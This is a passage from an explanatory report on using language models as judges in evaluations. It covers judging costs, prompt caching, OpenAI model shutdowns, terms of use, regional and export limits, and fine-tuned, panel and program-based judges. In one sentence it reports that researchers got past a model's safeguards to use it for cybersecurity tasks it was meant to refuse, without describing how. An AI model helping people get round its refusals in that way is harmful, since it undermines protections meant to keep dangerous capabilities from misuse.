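where *n* is the number of pairs. With 10,000 pairs the margin is about 1 percentage point, and with a million it is 0.1 points. The smaller sample would cost $320 with Astra in both orders, which is one hundredth of the full price. Grading the other 990,000 pairs would reduce random error but not the judge's biases, which could easily exceed 1 point. Sampling does not help if each item needs its own verdict, for example when a company wants to find every harmful conversation.

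Dropping test tasks to cut costs works less well for agents. Hugging Face describes research that cut the computing cost of HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 while barely changing the models' ranking. For agent benchmarks, the best comparable reduction was a factor of 2 to 3.5. Each agent task is long and its result varies from run to run, so evaluators can't drop as many tasks without changing the ranking.

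### Prompt caching

A judge's prompts usually repeat a lot of text, because the instructions, criteria and worked examples stay the same while the question and answers change. Prompt caching lets the provider avoid processing the repeated text every time.

A language model's computation for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with exactly the same text, the calculations for that text are the same. The provider can store them after the first request and reuse them for the next. This caching does not change the judge's verdicts, because the judge still works from the whole prompt.

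OpenAI charges $0.40 per million cached tokens for Astra instead of $8. Storing them for 30 minutes costs $10 per million, so caching saves money from the second use.

Caching makes worked examples much cheaper. At Astra's prices, the 5,200-token prompt would cost 5.0 cents per verdict without caching, about three times as much as the plain version. If the 4,200 tokens of examples come first and the provider has stored them, the cost is 1.8 cents, a tenth more than the plain version. The examples have to come before the question because caching only reuses text up to the point where the prompts differ.

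### Microsoft's reordered prompts

Microsoft had this problem in Foundry, its service for building and testing AI applications. *Making evaluations cost-efficient*, a Microsoft blog post from October 2026, reports that Foundry makes hundreds of thousands of judge calls a day. The judge prompts used to give the instructions first, then the item to be graded, then the criteria and examples. Microsoft's system reuses the shared beginning of prompts only if it is at least 1,024 tokens long, and these prompts began to differ after a few hundred.

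After engineers moved the item being graded to the end of the prompt, the cached share of input tokens in prompts for judging agents rose from under 1% to about 70% on a typical day. Microsoft puts the usual discount on cached tokens at 50% to 90%, so a 70% share would cut the input bill by 35% to 63% and leave the output bill unchanged.

Caching doesn't affect the judge's scores, but reordering the prompt might, since judges can be sensitive to where text appears. Microsoft therefore compared scores before and after reordering for six evaluators, on five to seven items each. All 38 scores matched, which is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out small effects. If the new order changed 7% of scores, a test of 38 would still show no changes about one time in sixteen. With at most seven items per evaluator, the test could easily miss a change in a fifth of any one evaluator's scores.

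Microsoft also tested grading five or six criteria in one call instead of separate calls. This cut input tokens by 61% to 71%, because the judge read the answer only once. But the judge then writes its verdicts one after another, and an early one may influence the rest. Anyone who combines criteria this way should check the verdicts again.

Only Microsoft can see the traffic in its own service, so its figures for judge calls and cached tokens are the best available, but outsiders can't verify them and the company has a commercial interest in making its service look efficient. The 70% may also be a poor guide to other workloads. In Microsoft's smaller controlled test, the gain in cached share ranged from 25% for an evaluator of coherence to 82% for one that checks whether an agent kept to its task, and Microsoft notes that the share falls as the items get longer. Because providers price cached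 tokens separately, others who run evaluations can measure the saving on their own bills.

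## Access records: terms of use, regional limits and withdrawn models

OpenAI never published GPT-4's weights, the learned numbers needed to run the model. Evaluators had to send requests to OpenAI or its partner Microsoft, so they could use GPT-4 as a judge only on those companies' terms and only while the companies offered it. The same is true of most judges in the studies above.

### The TruthfulQA judge

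TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark, has 817 questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. It scores truthfulness and informativeness separately, because an answer can be true but useless. For example, "I have no comment" is a truthful but uninformative reply to a question about which books are still banned in Canada. Because human grading was expensive, TruthfulQA used a copy of Curie, a version of GPT-3, fine-tuned on about 22,000 answers labelled true or false. A second copy was trained to judge informativeness. The truthfulness judge matched human labels 90% to 96% of the time in the paper's own tests.

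Both judges ran on OpenAI's servers. In August 2023, OpenAI announced that on 4 January 2024 it would shut down every model that customers had fine-tuned through its original service. Customers could train a new judge on a newer model, and OpenAI recommended davinci-002 as the replacement for Curie. OpenAI then shut down the fine-tuned versions of davinci-002 in October 2026, so judges retrained on that model also became unavailable.

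By February 2024, the Allen Institute for AI had trained two replacement judges from Llama 2 7B, an open model. In the accompanying notes, yizhongw explains that the original evaluation could no longer be run because Curie was unavailable, and warns that the new judges may fail on questions from outside TruthfulQA.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes*, trained another pair from Llama 3 8B and reported an accuracy of 93% for truthfulness and 94% for informativeness. Their judge reads a question and an answer and replies "yes" or "no", and the score comes from the probabilities of those two words:

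score = *p*(yes) / (*p*(yes) + *p*(no))

If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

An accuracy of 93% is about as good as the original judge's, but two equally accurate judges can still disagree. If each is wrong on 7% of answers, their verdicts may differ on anywhere from 0% to 14% of answers. Chen and colleagues tested a method that rewrites users' questions, and it raised Llama 3 8B's truthfulness score from 76.8% to 80.6%. That comparison is fair because the same judge graded both sets of answers. A 3.8-point gap between a score from this judge and an older score from Curie would mean much less, since the change of judge could account for all of it.

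Researchers could replace Curie because TruthfulQA came with labelled answers for training and testing a successor. Prompted GPT-4 judges usually have no such training set. To save time and money, Chen and colleagues used Llama 3 8B without further training to grade K-QA, a medical test originally graded by GPT-4. Its verdicts were right only 70% of the time. The two accuracy figures are only loosely comparable because the tasks differ, but a small open model clearly can't take over every judging job without further training.

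### GPT-4's shutdown dates

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 in stages, and its successors are following.

| Models | Notice | Shutdown | Notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 and two previews of GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-4-0125-preview) | 26 September 2025 | 26 March 2026 | 6 months |
| gpt-4-0613, GPT-4 Turbo and the first GPT-4o snapshot | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months |
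| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| The remaining GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

The records contain at least one error. OpenAI's April 2026 email to customers, copied in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, listed gpt-4-1106-preview for shutdown in October. A developer replied that the model had already stopped working in March, which matches OpenAI's list of past shutdowns.

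OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as models tuned for coding. It says it may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months, although neither is obviously a specialised variant and OpenAI cited no safety or compliance problem in the notice. The older GPT-4 snapshots and GPT-5 got the full six months, so an evaluator relying on this policy would have had good reason to expect the same for GPT-4.1.

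OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team and keep using a model after its shutdown date. That might suit a large company with a judge built into its products, but a university group that wants to repeat a published benchmark is less likely to have the budget.

### Fine-tuning and Evals

OpenAI is also closing the service that lets customers fine-tune its models. On 7 May 2026 it closed to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can train new models until 6 January 2027.

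A model that a customer has already fine-tuned will run only until OpenAI shuts down its base model. In July 2026, a developer in the *Deprecation notice* thread listed the models that would remain available after the October shutdowns and marked four as open to fine-tuning: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions. All four are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, eight days after training ends. If the list is complete, no judge fine-tuned through this service will run on OpenAI's standard API after that date. The TruthfulQA judge stopped working three years earlier, when OpenAI shut down its base model.

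Evals was an OpenAI product in which customers could keep test questions, run models on them and grade the answers, often with another model. OpenAI announced its closure on 3 June 2026, made existing tests read-only at the end of October and set the shutdown for 30 November. It directs customers to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool. OpenAI's store of reusable prompts was due to close on the same day, so any team that kept its judge's instructions there had to copy them before then. The exact wording of a judge prompt is part of the measurement, so losing it would make old scores hard to interpret even if the model were still available.

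### Benchmarks that named a withdrawn judge

The table below lists several well-known benchmarks that specify an OpenAI model as the judge. Arena-Hard, the only one not introduced earlier, is a set of difficult questions drawn mostly from Chatbot Arena.

| Benchmark | Judge | Shutdown of that judge |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, original results | gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 |
| MT-Bench, later runs | gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 |
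| AlpacaEval 2 | gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March 2026 |
| Arena-Hard, 2024 version | gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March 2026 |
| PaperBench | o3-mini | 23 October 2026 |
| Arena-Hard, 2025 version | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1 |
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 |

MT-Bench has two rows because its judge changed while the benchmark stayed the same. Zheng and colleagues first released their paper on 9 June 2023, four days before OpenAI announced gpt-4-0613, so the original verdicts almost certainly came from gpt-4-0314. The published scripts used the model name "gpt-4", which OpenAI later pointed to the newer snapshot, so anyone who ran the same scripts in 2024 would have used a different judge. Using a dated name such as gpt-4-0613 prevents this but doesn't delay the snapshot's shutdown.

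Losing a baseline model matters less than losing a judge. AlpacaEval 2's baseline answers from GPT-4 Turbo are in a public file, so a new judge can use them even if GPT-4 Turbo is withdrawn.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, its cheap model, as the replacement for GPT-4.1. This advice is for customers in general, so it is not evidence that Luna grades HealthBench responses as strictly as GPT-4.1 did.

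### Comparing scores from different judges

Suppose an old model has a score from judge A, which no longer runs, and a new model has a score from judge B. The difference between the two scores has two parts:

B(new) − A(old) = [B(new) − B(old)] + [B(old) − A(old)]

The first bracket compares the two models under one judge, which is the comparison the evaluator wants. The second measures the effect of changing the judge while the answers stay the same. The published scores give only the sum of the two, so to separate them the evaluator needs B(old), the score the new judge gives the old model's stored answers.

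Here is an invented example with win rates against a fixed opponent.

| Model | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model X | 62% | 54% |
| Old model Y | 55% | 53% |
| New model Z | Not available | 58% |

Z's published score is 4 points lower than X's (58% against 62%), but Z scores 4 points higher when the same judge scores both (58% against 54%). The change of judge lowered X's score by 8 points, which hid Z's improvement over X.

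Subtracting the new judge's average effect from every old score can misstate the gap between models, because a change of judge can affect each model differently. Here judge B scores X 8 points lower than judge A does and Y 2 points lower, an average of 5. Subtracting 5 from both old scores would put X at 57% and Y at 50%, a gap of 7 points, but the gap under judge B is 1 point. Real judges could easily differ in this way. If X writes long answers and judge A rewards length more than judge B does, X's score will drop more when the judge changes. Self-preference has a similar effect when one of the judges is related to a model in the comparison.

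Regrading requires the old answers, and many papers publish only averages. If the answers are lost and the model that wrote them has been withdrawn, nobody can produce them again. Evaluators should therefore keep the questions, the answers, the judge's prompt and each verdict. They can then compare a new judge with a retired one on the same material, though they can't get the retired judge's verdicts on anything new.

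OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models and compare the results before switching. For a judge, the best representative requests are answers it has already graded. HealthBench users can do this with GPT-4.1 on answers from current models until 14 January 2027, after which only GPT-4.1's saved verdicts will remain.

Regrading makes the scores comparable but doesn't show which judge is right. Judge B may give X lower scores because it detects errors that judge A missed, or because it is biased against X's style. To find out, the evaluator needs human labels or answer keys for some of the same answers.

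### Terms on competing models

Customers also accept limits on how they use the verdicts. Since before GPT-4 became the usual judge, OpenAI's terms have prohibited using its models' output, which includes verdicts, to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms have a similar rule. Anyone who wants to train a cheaper judge on GPT-4's verdicts therefore has to consider whether that judge would compete with OpenAI.

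Whether OpenAI's terms allow a judge trained on GPT-4 output probably depends on what the judge does and who receives it. OpenAI's business terms from late 2023 allowed customers to use output to develop models intended mainly to classify or organise data, as long as they didn't distribute those models or sell access to them. A judge that returns only a label and a probability fits that description well if a company keeps it for internal use. Publishing its weights would take it outside the exception. This would break the terms only if the judge also counted as a competitor, but the researcher would no longer have clear permission. A judge that also writes explanations and can answer general questions is closer to the products that OpenAI sells.

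Using GPT-4 only to measure a rival model seems safer than training that model on GPT-4's verdicts, but the boundary is unclear. If a developer generates many answers, has GPT-4 pick the best and trains a chatbot on those, the verdicts directly shape a competing model. They still influence it, but much less, when the developer reads a win rate once a month and then decides what to work on.

Open models can carry restrictions too. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred people from using the models' output to improve language models outside the Llama family, though Meta relaxed this rule with Llama 3.1. Training on human labels avoids the problem if the labels' own licence allows it. The open TruthfulQA judges were trained mainly on human labels, so OpenAI's terms restricted them much less than they would restrict a judge trained to imitate GPT-4.

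### Regional limits and private data

OpenAI offers its API only in listed countries and territories. Mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea have not been on the list, and in July 2024 the company began blocking requests from unsupported places more strictly. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and excluded companies with majority owners in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. A research group in Shanghai could download AlpacaEval's questions and stored answers but had no direct, permitted way to send them to the official judge at OpenAI. It could use another provider's version of the model, if local rules and the provider's terms allowed it, or a different judge, which would again make scores hard to compare.

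Private data can rule out a hosted judge even where the service is available. Grading a summary of a patient's record, for example, means sending the record to another company. US hospitals normally need a contract called a business associate agreement before a supplier may handle identifiable patient data for them. In the European Union, data protection law requires a legal basis for the processing and a contract with the company that carries it out.

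Data agreements can restrict the use of GPT-4 even on records with names removed. Researchers must sign one before they can use MIMIC, a large collection of US hospital records without names. In April 2023 PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC, told them that the agreement forbids sharing the records with third parties, including by pasting them into ChatGPT or sending them through OpenAI's API. It pointed them to certain cloud services with stricter settings, under which the provider's staff would not review the data. Researchers can meet such conditions, but the paperwork may take longer than the evaluation. They can avoid sending the records to a third party by running an open model on the hospital's own computers.

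### The June 2026 export controls

Governments can also cut off access to a judge model, with much less warning than a provider's notice period gives. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

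Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it for cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

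The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). An evaluator using Fable 5 as a judge that month would have had to wait nearly three weeks or finish with another model.

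Export controls traditionally apply to goods that move between countries. Tech Policy Press points out that a hosted model's weights stay in the United States and only access to the model crosses the border. Rozenshtein considered the government's legal authority plausible, though the facts were still unclear three days after the order. If that view is right, a foreign evaluator's access to an American judge model depends on US policy.

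In the same month as the Anthropic order, OpenAI, under pressure from the Trump administration, at first limited GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October 2026, described the resulting arrangement as a de facto licensing system. The government had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Both interventions concerned the newest and most capable models. An evaluator can reduce the risk of such restrictions by choosing a slightly older judge, but that judge is likely to reach its ordinary shutdown date sooner.

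### Why companies retire models

In its April 2026 email, OpenAI said it was shutting models down to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model. It had attributed the previous round of shutdowns to declining use. When it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose the model each day and that retiring it would free the company to improve the models most people use. OpenAI made no change to the API at the time, and announced GPT-4o's withdrawal there eight and a half months later.

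These are reasonable commercial grounds, since a company has to keep hardware ready and maintain software for every model it offers, even if few people use it. But the number of current users is a poor measure of an old judge's value to research. Hundreds of published AlpacaEval scores depend on gpt-4-1106-preview, even if only a few people run it in a given month. Developers in the *Deprecation notice* thread also disputed the claim about reliability. One argued that removing models people had relied on for years makes the service less reliable, and another planned to move to open models instead of fine-tuning with OpenAI again.

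### The case for open weights

Bavaresco and colleagues warned that a company may retrain or retire a closed model at any time, making later comparisons invalid or impossible. An evaluator who has saved an open model's weights can keep running it, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, treats that loss of control as a problem for governments that want to contain dangerous models, but it is an advantage for someone who needs the same judge in five years. Bavaresco and colleagues also found only a small gap between GPT-4o and the best large open models in their tests, so choosing an open judge in 2024 need not have meant a large loss of accuracy.

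A model with open weights can still be hard to run, and its verdicts can be hard to reproduce. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes of memory, too much for a single one of the 80-gigabyte processors common in research. An 8-billion-weight model needs 16 gigabytes and fits on a good desktop graphics card. The evaluator must also save the prompt, settings and software version, because small numerical differences can change a close verdict. A hosting company that rents out an open model can withdraw it, but another host can offer the same weights.

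A fixed judge can also become less accurate as the answers it grades improve, as Li found with software repairs. An evaluator who keeps an open judge for continuity still has to check it periodically against fresh human labels.

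## Tests of smaller judges as replacements for GPT-4

Evaluators could avoid GPT-4's shutdown dates and most of its cost by running an open judge on their own hardware. In 2023, the open models small enough for this were poor judges. When Llama 2 13B scored answers to MT-Bench questions, its scores had almost no correlation with GPT-4's (−0.02). Researchers therefore tried training small models to grade.

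### Training Prometheus

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, had GPT-4 write nearly all of the training examples:

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics, each with a criterion and a description of what earns every score from 1 to 5.
2. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 rubrics.
3. GPT-4 wrote 20 user requests to suit each rubric, 20,000 in all.
4. For each request, GPT-4 wrote five answers, one to deserve each score, with feedback explaining the score. It also wrote an extra top-scoring answer to serve as a reference.

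The training set contained 100,000 graded answers, with equal numbers at every score so that a model could not do well in training by favouring one score. Kim and colleagues used it to fine-tune Llama 2 13B to read the request, answer, rubric and reference answer, then write feedback followed by a score. Anyone generating a similar training set with a current OpenAI model would have to consider the company's limits on training with its output.

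GPT-4 wrote each answer here to match a requested score, and that score became the label. When GPT-4 later graded similar answers without knowing the requested scores, its grades had a correlation of only 0.74 with them. Prometheus reached 0.86, but it had trained on 100,000 examples that GPT-4 wrote in this way.

The better-known comparison uses human scores for 45 answers. Prometheus had a correlation of 0.897 with human raters, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for Prometheus runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so the test can't show whether it or GPT-4 agrees more closely with human raters. The test also left out coding and mathematics, where Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is hard to match. In 58.6% of comparisons, raters preferred Prometheus's written feedback to GPT-4's. They most often rejected GPT-4's feedback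 for being too general and Prometheus's for being too critical.

Prometheus did worse in larger tests. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.47 with GPT-4's on MT-Bench, the Vicuna questions and FLASK, a benchmark with 12 broad rubrics. Repeated runs of GPT-4 had correlations of 0.84 to 0.95. Prometheus agreed with human votes from MT-Bench 57.7% of the time, with ties counted, compared with 63.9% for GPT-4 and 52.3% for Llama 2 13B before the training. The training therefore closed about half of the gap between Llama 2 13B and GPT-4.

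Prometheus also needs a good reference answer for every question. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version without references, its correlation with the intended scores fell from 0.86 to 0.64. Leaving out the rubrics or the written feedback lowered the correlation less.

### Prometheus 2

The first Prometheus could only score one answer at a time. To add comparisons, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, paired the graded answers, counted the higher-scoring one as the winner, and had GPT-4 Turbo explain the differences. They trained one copy of a model to score and another to compare, then merged the two. In the simplest kind of merging, each weight in the new model is an average:

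merged weight = α × scoring judge's weight + (1 − α) × comparing judge's weight

The two copies can be merged because they start from the same model, so every number in one has a counterpart in the other. Kim and colleagues used a variant of this formula. On three sets of human preferences, the larger merged judge averaged 79.2%, while a single model trained on both tasks averaged 75.3%. They say they can't fully explain why merging works better.

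The larger version of Prometheus 2, built from the open model Mixtral 8x7B, had a correlation of 0.555 with human scores on FLASK, compared with 0.449 for the first Prometheus and 0.679 for GPT-4 Turbo. On MT-Bench votes without ties, it agreed with people 72.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for GPT-4 Turbo. But Mixtral reached 71.4% on those votes with only a prompt, so the special training added only 0.6 points there. The training added 6 to 8 points on the two other sets of human preferences.

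Prometheus 2 scores an answer from 1 to 5 or picks the better of two answers. Anyone who wants a ten-point scale or a checklist would probably have to retrain it, whereas GPT-4 needs only a new prompt.

### Fine-tuned judges on unfamiliar tasks

Developers usually test a fine-tuned judge on data much like its training data. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran each of four such judges on the others' tests. In three of the tests, the judge picks the better of two answers, and the figures are rates of agreement with the test's labels. In Prometheus's test, the judge gives scores, so the Prometheus column shows a correlation.

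| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

On its own test, each judge scored within 7 points of GPT-4 Turbo, except Prometheus, which scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo. On other tests, most of the judges scored well below GPT-4 Turbo, although Auto-J did better than PandaLM on PandaLM's test. GPT-4 produced the labels for JudgeLM's and Prometheus's tests, so a high score on either mainly shows that a judge can predict GPT-4's labels.

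The gaps were wider on material that none of the four judges had been trained for. On two-turn conversations from MT-Bench, they scored between 49% and 55%, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 67%. On the ordinary pairs in LLMBar, they scored 53% to 70%, against 93.5%. On the LLMBar pairs designed so that the wrong answer looks better, they scored 17% to 47%, against 64% to 77%. Random guessing would score 50%, so these judges seem to have favored polished answers over ones that did what the user asked.

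Huang and colleagues also asked the judges to assess answers on a single quality. On a test of whether answers contain false statements, Auto-J got 58.3% right, a 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 47.9%, and GPT-4 Turbo 72.5%. Going back to the judges' original, general prompts barely changed the results, which suggests that the judges were not following the new instruction. But on a set of safety comparisons, a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

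Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turned these models into classifiers for one task. As further evidence, they trained DeBERTa, an older kind of language model about a twentieth of the size, to output only a label. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, compared with 82.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained to write its verdicts. It did much worse on Auto-J's test, probably because many of the texts were too long for it.

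I find the evidence that the fine-tuned judges are narrow convincing, but I'm less convinced by the explanation. The comparison did not include the same small models before fine-tuning, so it can't show how much general ability they lost in training and how much they never had. In the Prometheus study, training improved Llama 2's agreement with MT-Bench voters.

### CascadedEval

Huang and colleagues' remedy was to keep the fine-tuned judge for the items it handles well and send the rest to GPT-4. Their method, CascadedEval, measures confidence by how widely the judge spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For an output of *T* tokens, where *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v* at a given position, the measure is the average entropy:

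entropy = −(1/*T*) × Σ over positions Σ over tokens *p*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*)

Low entropy means high confidence. If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.99 and "B" 0.01, the entropy at that position is 0.06, compared with 0.69 if it gives each 0.5.

A refined version subtracts the entropy the model had on the same output before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning lowered the entropy a lot, the item probably resembles the training data. The subtraction requires running a second model and made little difference, raising Auto-J's average result on confident items by 0.7 points and lowering JudgeLM's by 0.1.

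CascadedEval sent GPT-4 Turbo the half of each test on which the fine-tuned judge was least confident. The table shows average accuracy over four tests, and the column for random choice gives the midpoint between the fine-tuned judge's accuracy and GPT-4 Turbo's.

| First judge | Alone | Random half to GPT-4 Turbo | Least confident half to GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
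| JudgeLM | 69.7% | 74.3% | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| Auto-J | 69.1% | 74.0% | 77.2% | 78.9% |

The cascade halved the API bill and lost less than 2 points. Most of its improvement over the small judge came from using GPT-4 Turbo for some items, and choosing those items by confidence added about 3 points.

The published accuracy on the safety test looks slightly too high. Auto-J was right on 82.1% of the half it kept, so even if the second judge were right on all of the other half, the total would be 91.0%, but the paper reports 93.9%. Correcting this would lower Auto-J's four-test average by at least 0.7 points.

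Sending on a fixed half of the cases also doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy on the half left to the smaller judge. Later cascades set the cut-off to guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with people.

### Grading newer models' answers

A fine-tuned judge learns from answers written by the models available at the time. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how such judges perform as models improve, using olympiad-style mathematics problems with known solutions. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer ones 42% to 50%. For each problem, the researchers paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and counted a judge as correct only if it picked the right answer in both orders.

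They fine-tuned three open models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, in three ways. One method had the judge imitate explanations by GPT-4o that led to the right verdict. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), contrasted those explanations with ones that led to the wrong verdict. The last combined both, and gave these results for the largest judge, Mistral 24B:

| Answers used for training | Accuracy on older models' answers | Accuracy on newer models' answers |
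|---|---|---|
| Older models' | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Newer models' | 68.5% | 71.1% |
| None | 40.8% | 38.0% |

All nine combinations of model and method did worse on newer answers after training on older ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The newer answers were apparently harder for every judge, which weakens this drop as evidence that trained judges become outdated. In the raw accuracies reported by Singh and colleagues, the trained judges lost 3.6 points on average, and the same models without training lost 3.5.

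Retraining gives better evidence because it changes the judge but keeps the test the same. On newer answers, judges trained on newer answers beat those trained on older ones by 4.1 points on average, and by up to 7.6. On older answers, they were only 1.1 points worse on average. If one judge has to evaluate both, it is therefore better to train it on the newer answers.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, retraining added 1.3 to 4.4 points, so whether it is needed depends on the task.

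Singh and colleagues also trained an old judge further on newer answers, and concluded that this removes most of the advantage of training a new one. Their accuracy figures contradict that. With DPO, Mistral 24B scored 65.4% on newer answers before the extra training and 66.1% after it, while a new judge scored 69.7%. One of the 8-billion-parameter judges did not improve at all. The paper's chart seems to show the gain over the old judge, which was close to zero, but the text describes it as the remaining gap to a new judge. The extra training was fairly short, so a longer run might work better.

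Judging answers to new questions was harder than judging new answers to familiar ones. The Mistral 24B judge trained on newer models' answers scored 81.3% on new answers to problems it had seen in training, but 71.1% on problems it had not seen. It may have partly learned the solutions to particular problems. A judge trained on a benchmark's questions could therefore score about 10 points higher on that benchmark than on a later edition with new questions.

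### Panels of small judges

Evaluators can also combine the judgments of several cheap models instead of training one. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at Cohere tested a panel of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on six datasets. Five contained factual questions that a model answers after looking up documents. For these, each judge decided only whether an answer matched a reference, and the majority verdict was final. On the sixth, Arena-Hard, the panel's score was the average of its members' scores.

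For three of the question sets, Verga and colleagues report Cohen's kappa against verdicts from Cohere's own human annotators.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three, but so did Haiku alone, and the panel led Haiku by at most 0.014. Little of the improvement over GPT-4 therefore came from voting.

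GPT-4's low score on Natural Questions depended partly on the prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that the model was checking answers against its own knowledge instead of comparing them with the reference. When they added an instruction not to overthink, its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

On Arena-Hard, the panel's ranking of models had a rank correlation of 0.778 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena votes, and GPT-4's had 0.667. The measure was Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order. These values would fit a list of nine models, which has 36 pairs. In that case, the panel matched Chatbot Arena on 32 pairs and GPT-4 on 30, a difference of two pairs.

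The three panel members together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. At those prices, a verdict with 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens would cost 0.21 cents from the panel, about an eighth of the 1.6 cents it would cost from GPT-4 Turbo. Haiku alone would have cost even less.

A panel also reduces the effect of each judge's self-preference, which appeared in this study too. On one of the question sets, each judge's scores were highest, relative to the human annotators' scores, for its own model's answers.

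Voting improves accuracy only if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they all fail on the same items, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

LLM judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, on items with 100 human labels each. The nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 points below what independent votes would achieve, and the best single judge did at least as well as the panel in every condition.

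A standard formula for correlated measurements shows why adding more judges doesn't help. If the average correlation between the errors of *n* judges is *r*, they are worth:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation *r* is about 0.44, nine judges are worth two independent votes, and a hundred would be worth only 2.3. Kohli found that established methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. The exact figures may not apply to open-ended answers, since the task had short, fixed labels. Later researchers have tried to learn which judge to trust on each item instead of counting every vote equally.

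### Criteria written as programs

Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, removed the language model from most of the grading. A strong model writes its criteria as short computer programs, and an ordinary processor then runs them on every answer. Their system, PAJAMA, works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 receives one of ten rubrics, such as clarity or relevance to the question, with ten example pairs and their verdicts. It writes a Python function that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. The researchers repeat this until they have 80 programs.
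2. Each program scores both answers in a pair, on a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1. If the two scores are very close, the program casts no vote.
3. The researchers test the programs on up to 500 labelled pairs, discard any that do worse than chance, and keep the best 8 to 21, depending on the dataset.
4. A statistical model estimates each program's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, and weights the votes accordingly.

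A program for logical coherence, for example, may add points when successive parts of an answer share words and subtract points when the text breaks off. It can't check whether a statement is true. Like the word-overlap measures that model judges replaced, the programs rely on surface features, but they use many more of them and don't need a reference answer.

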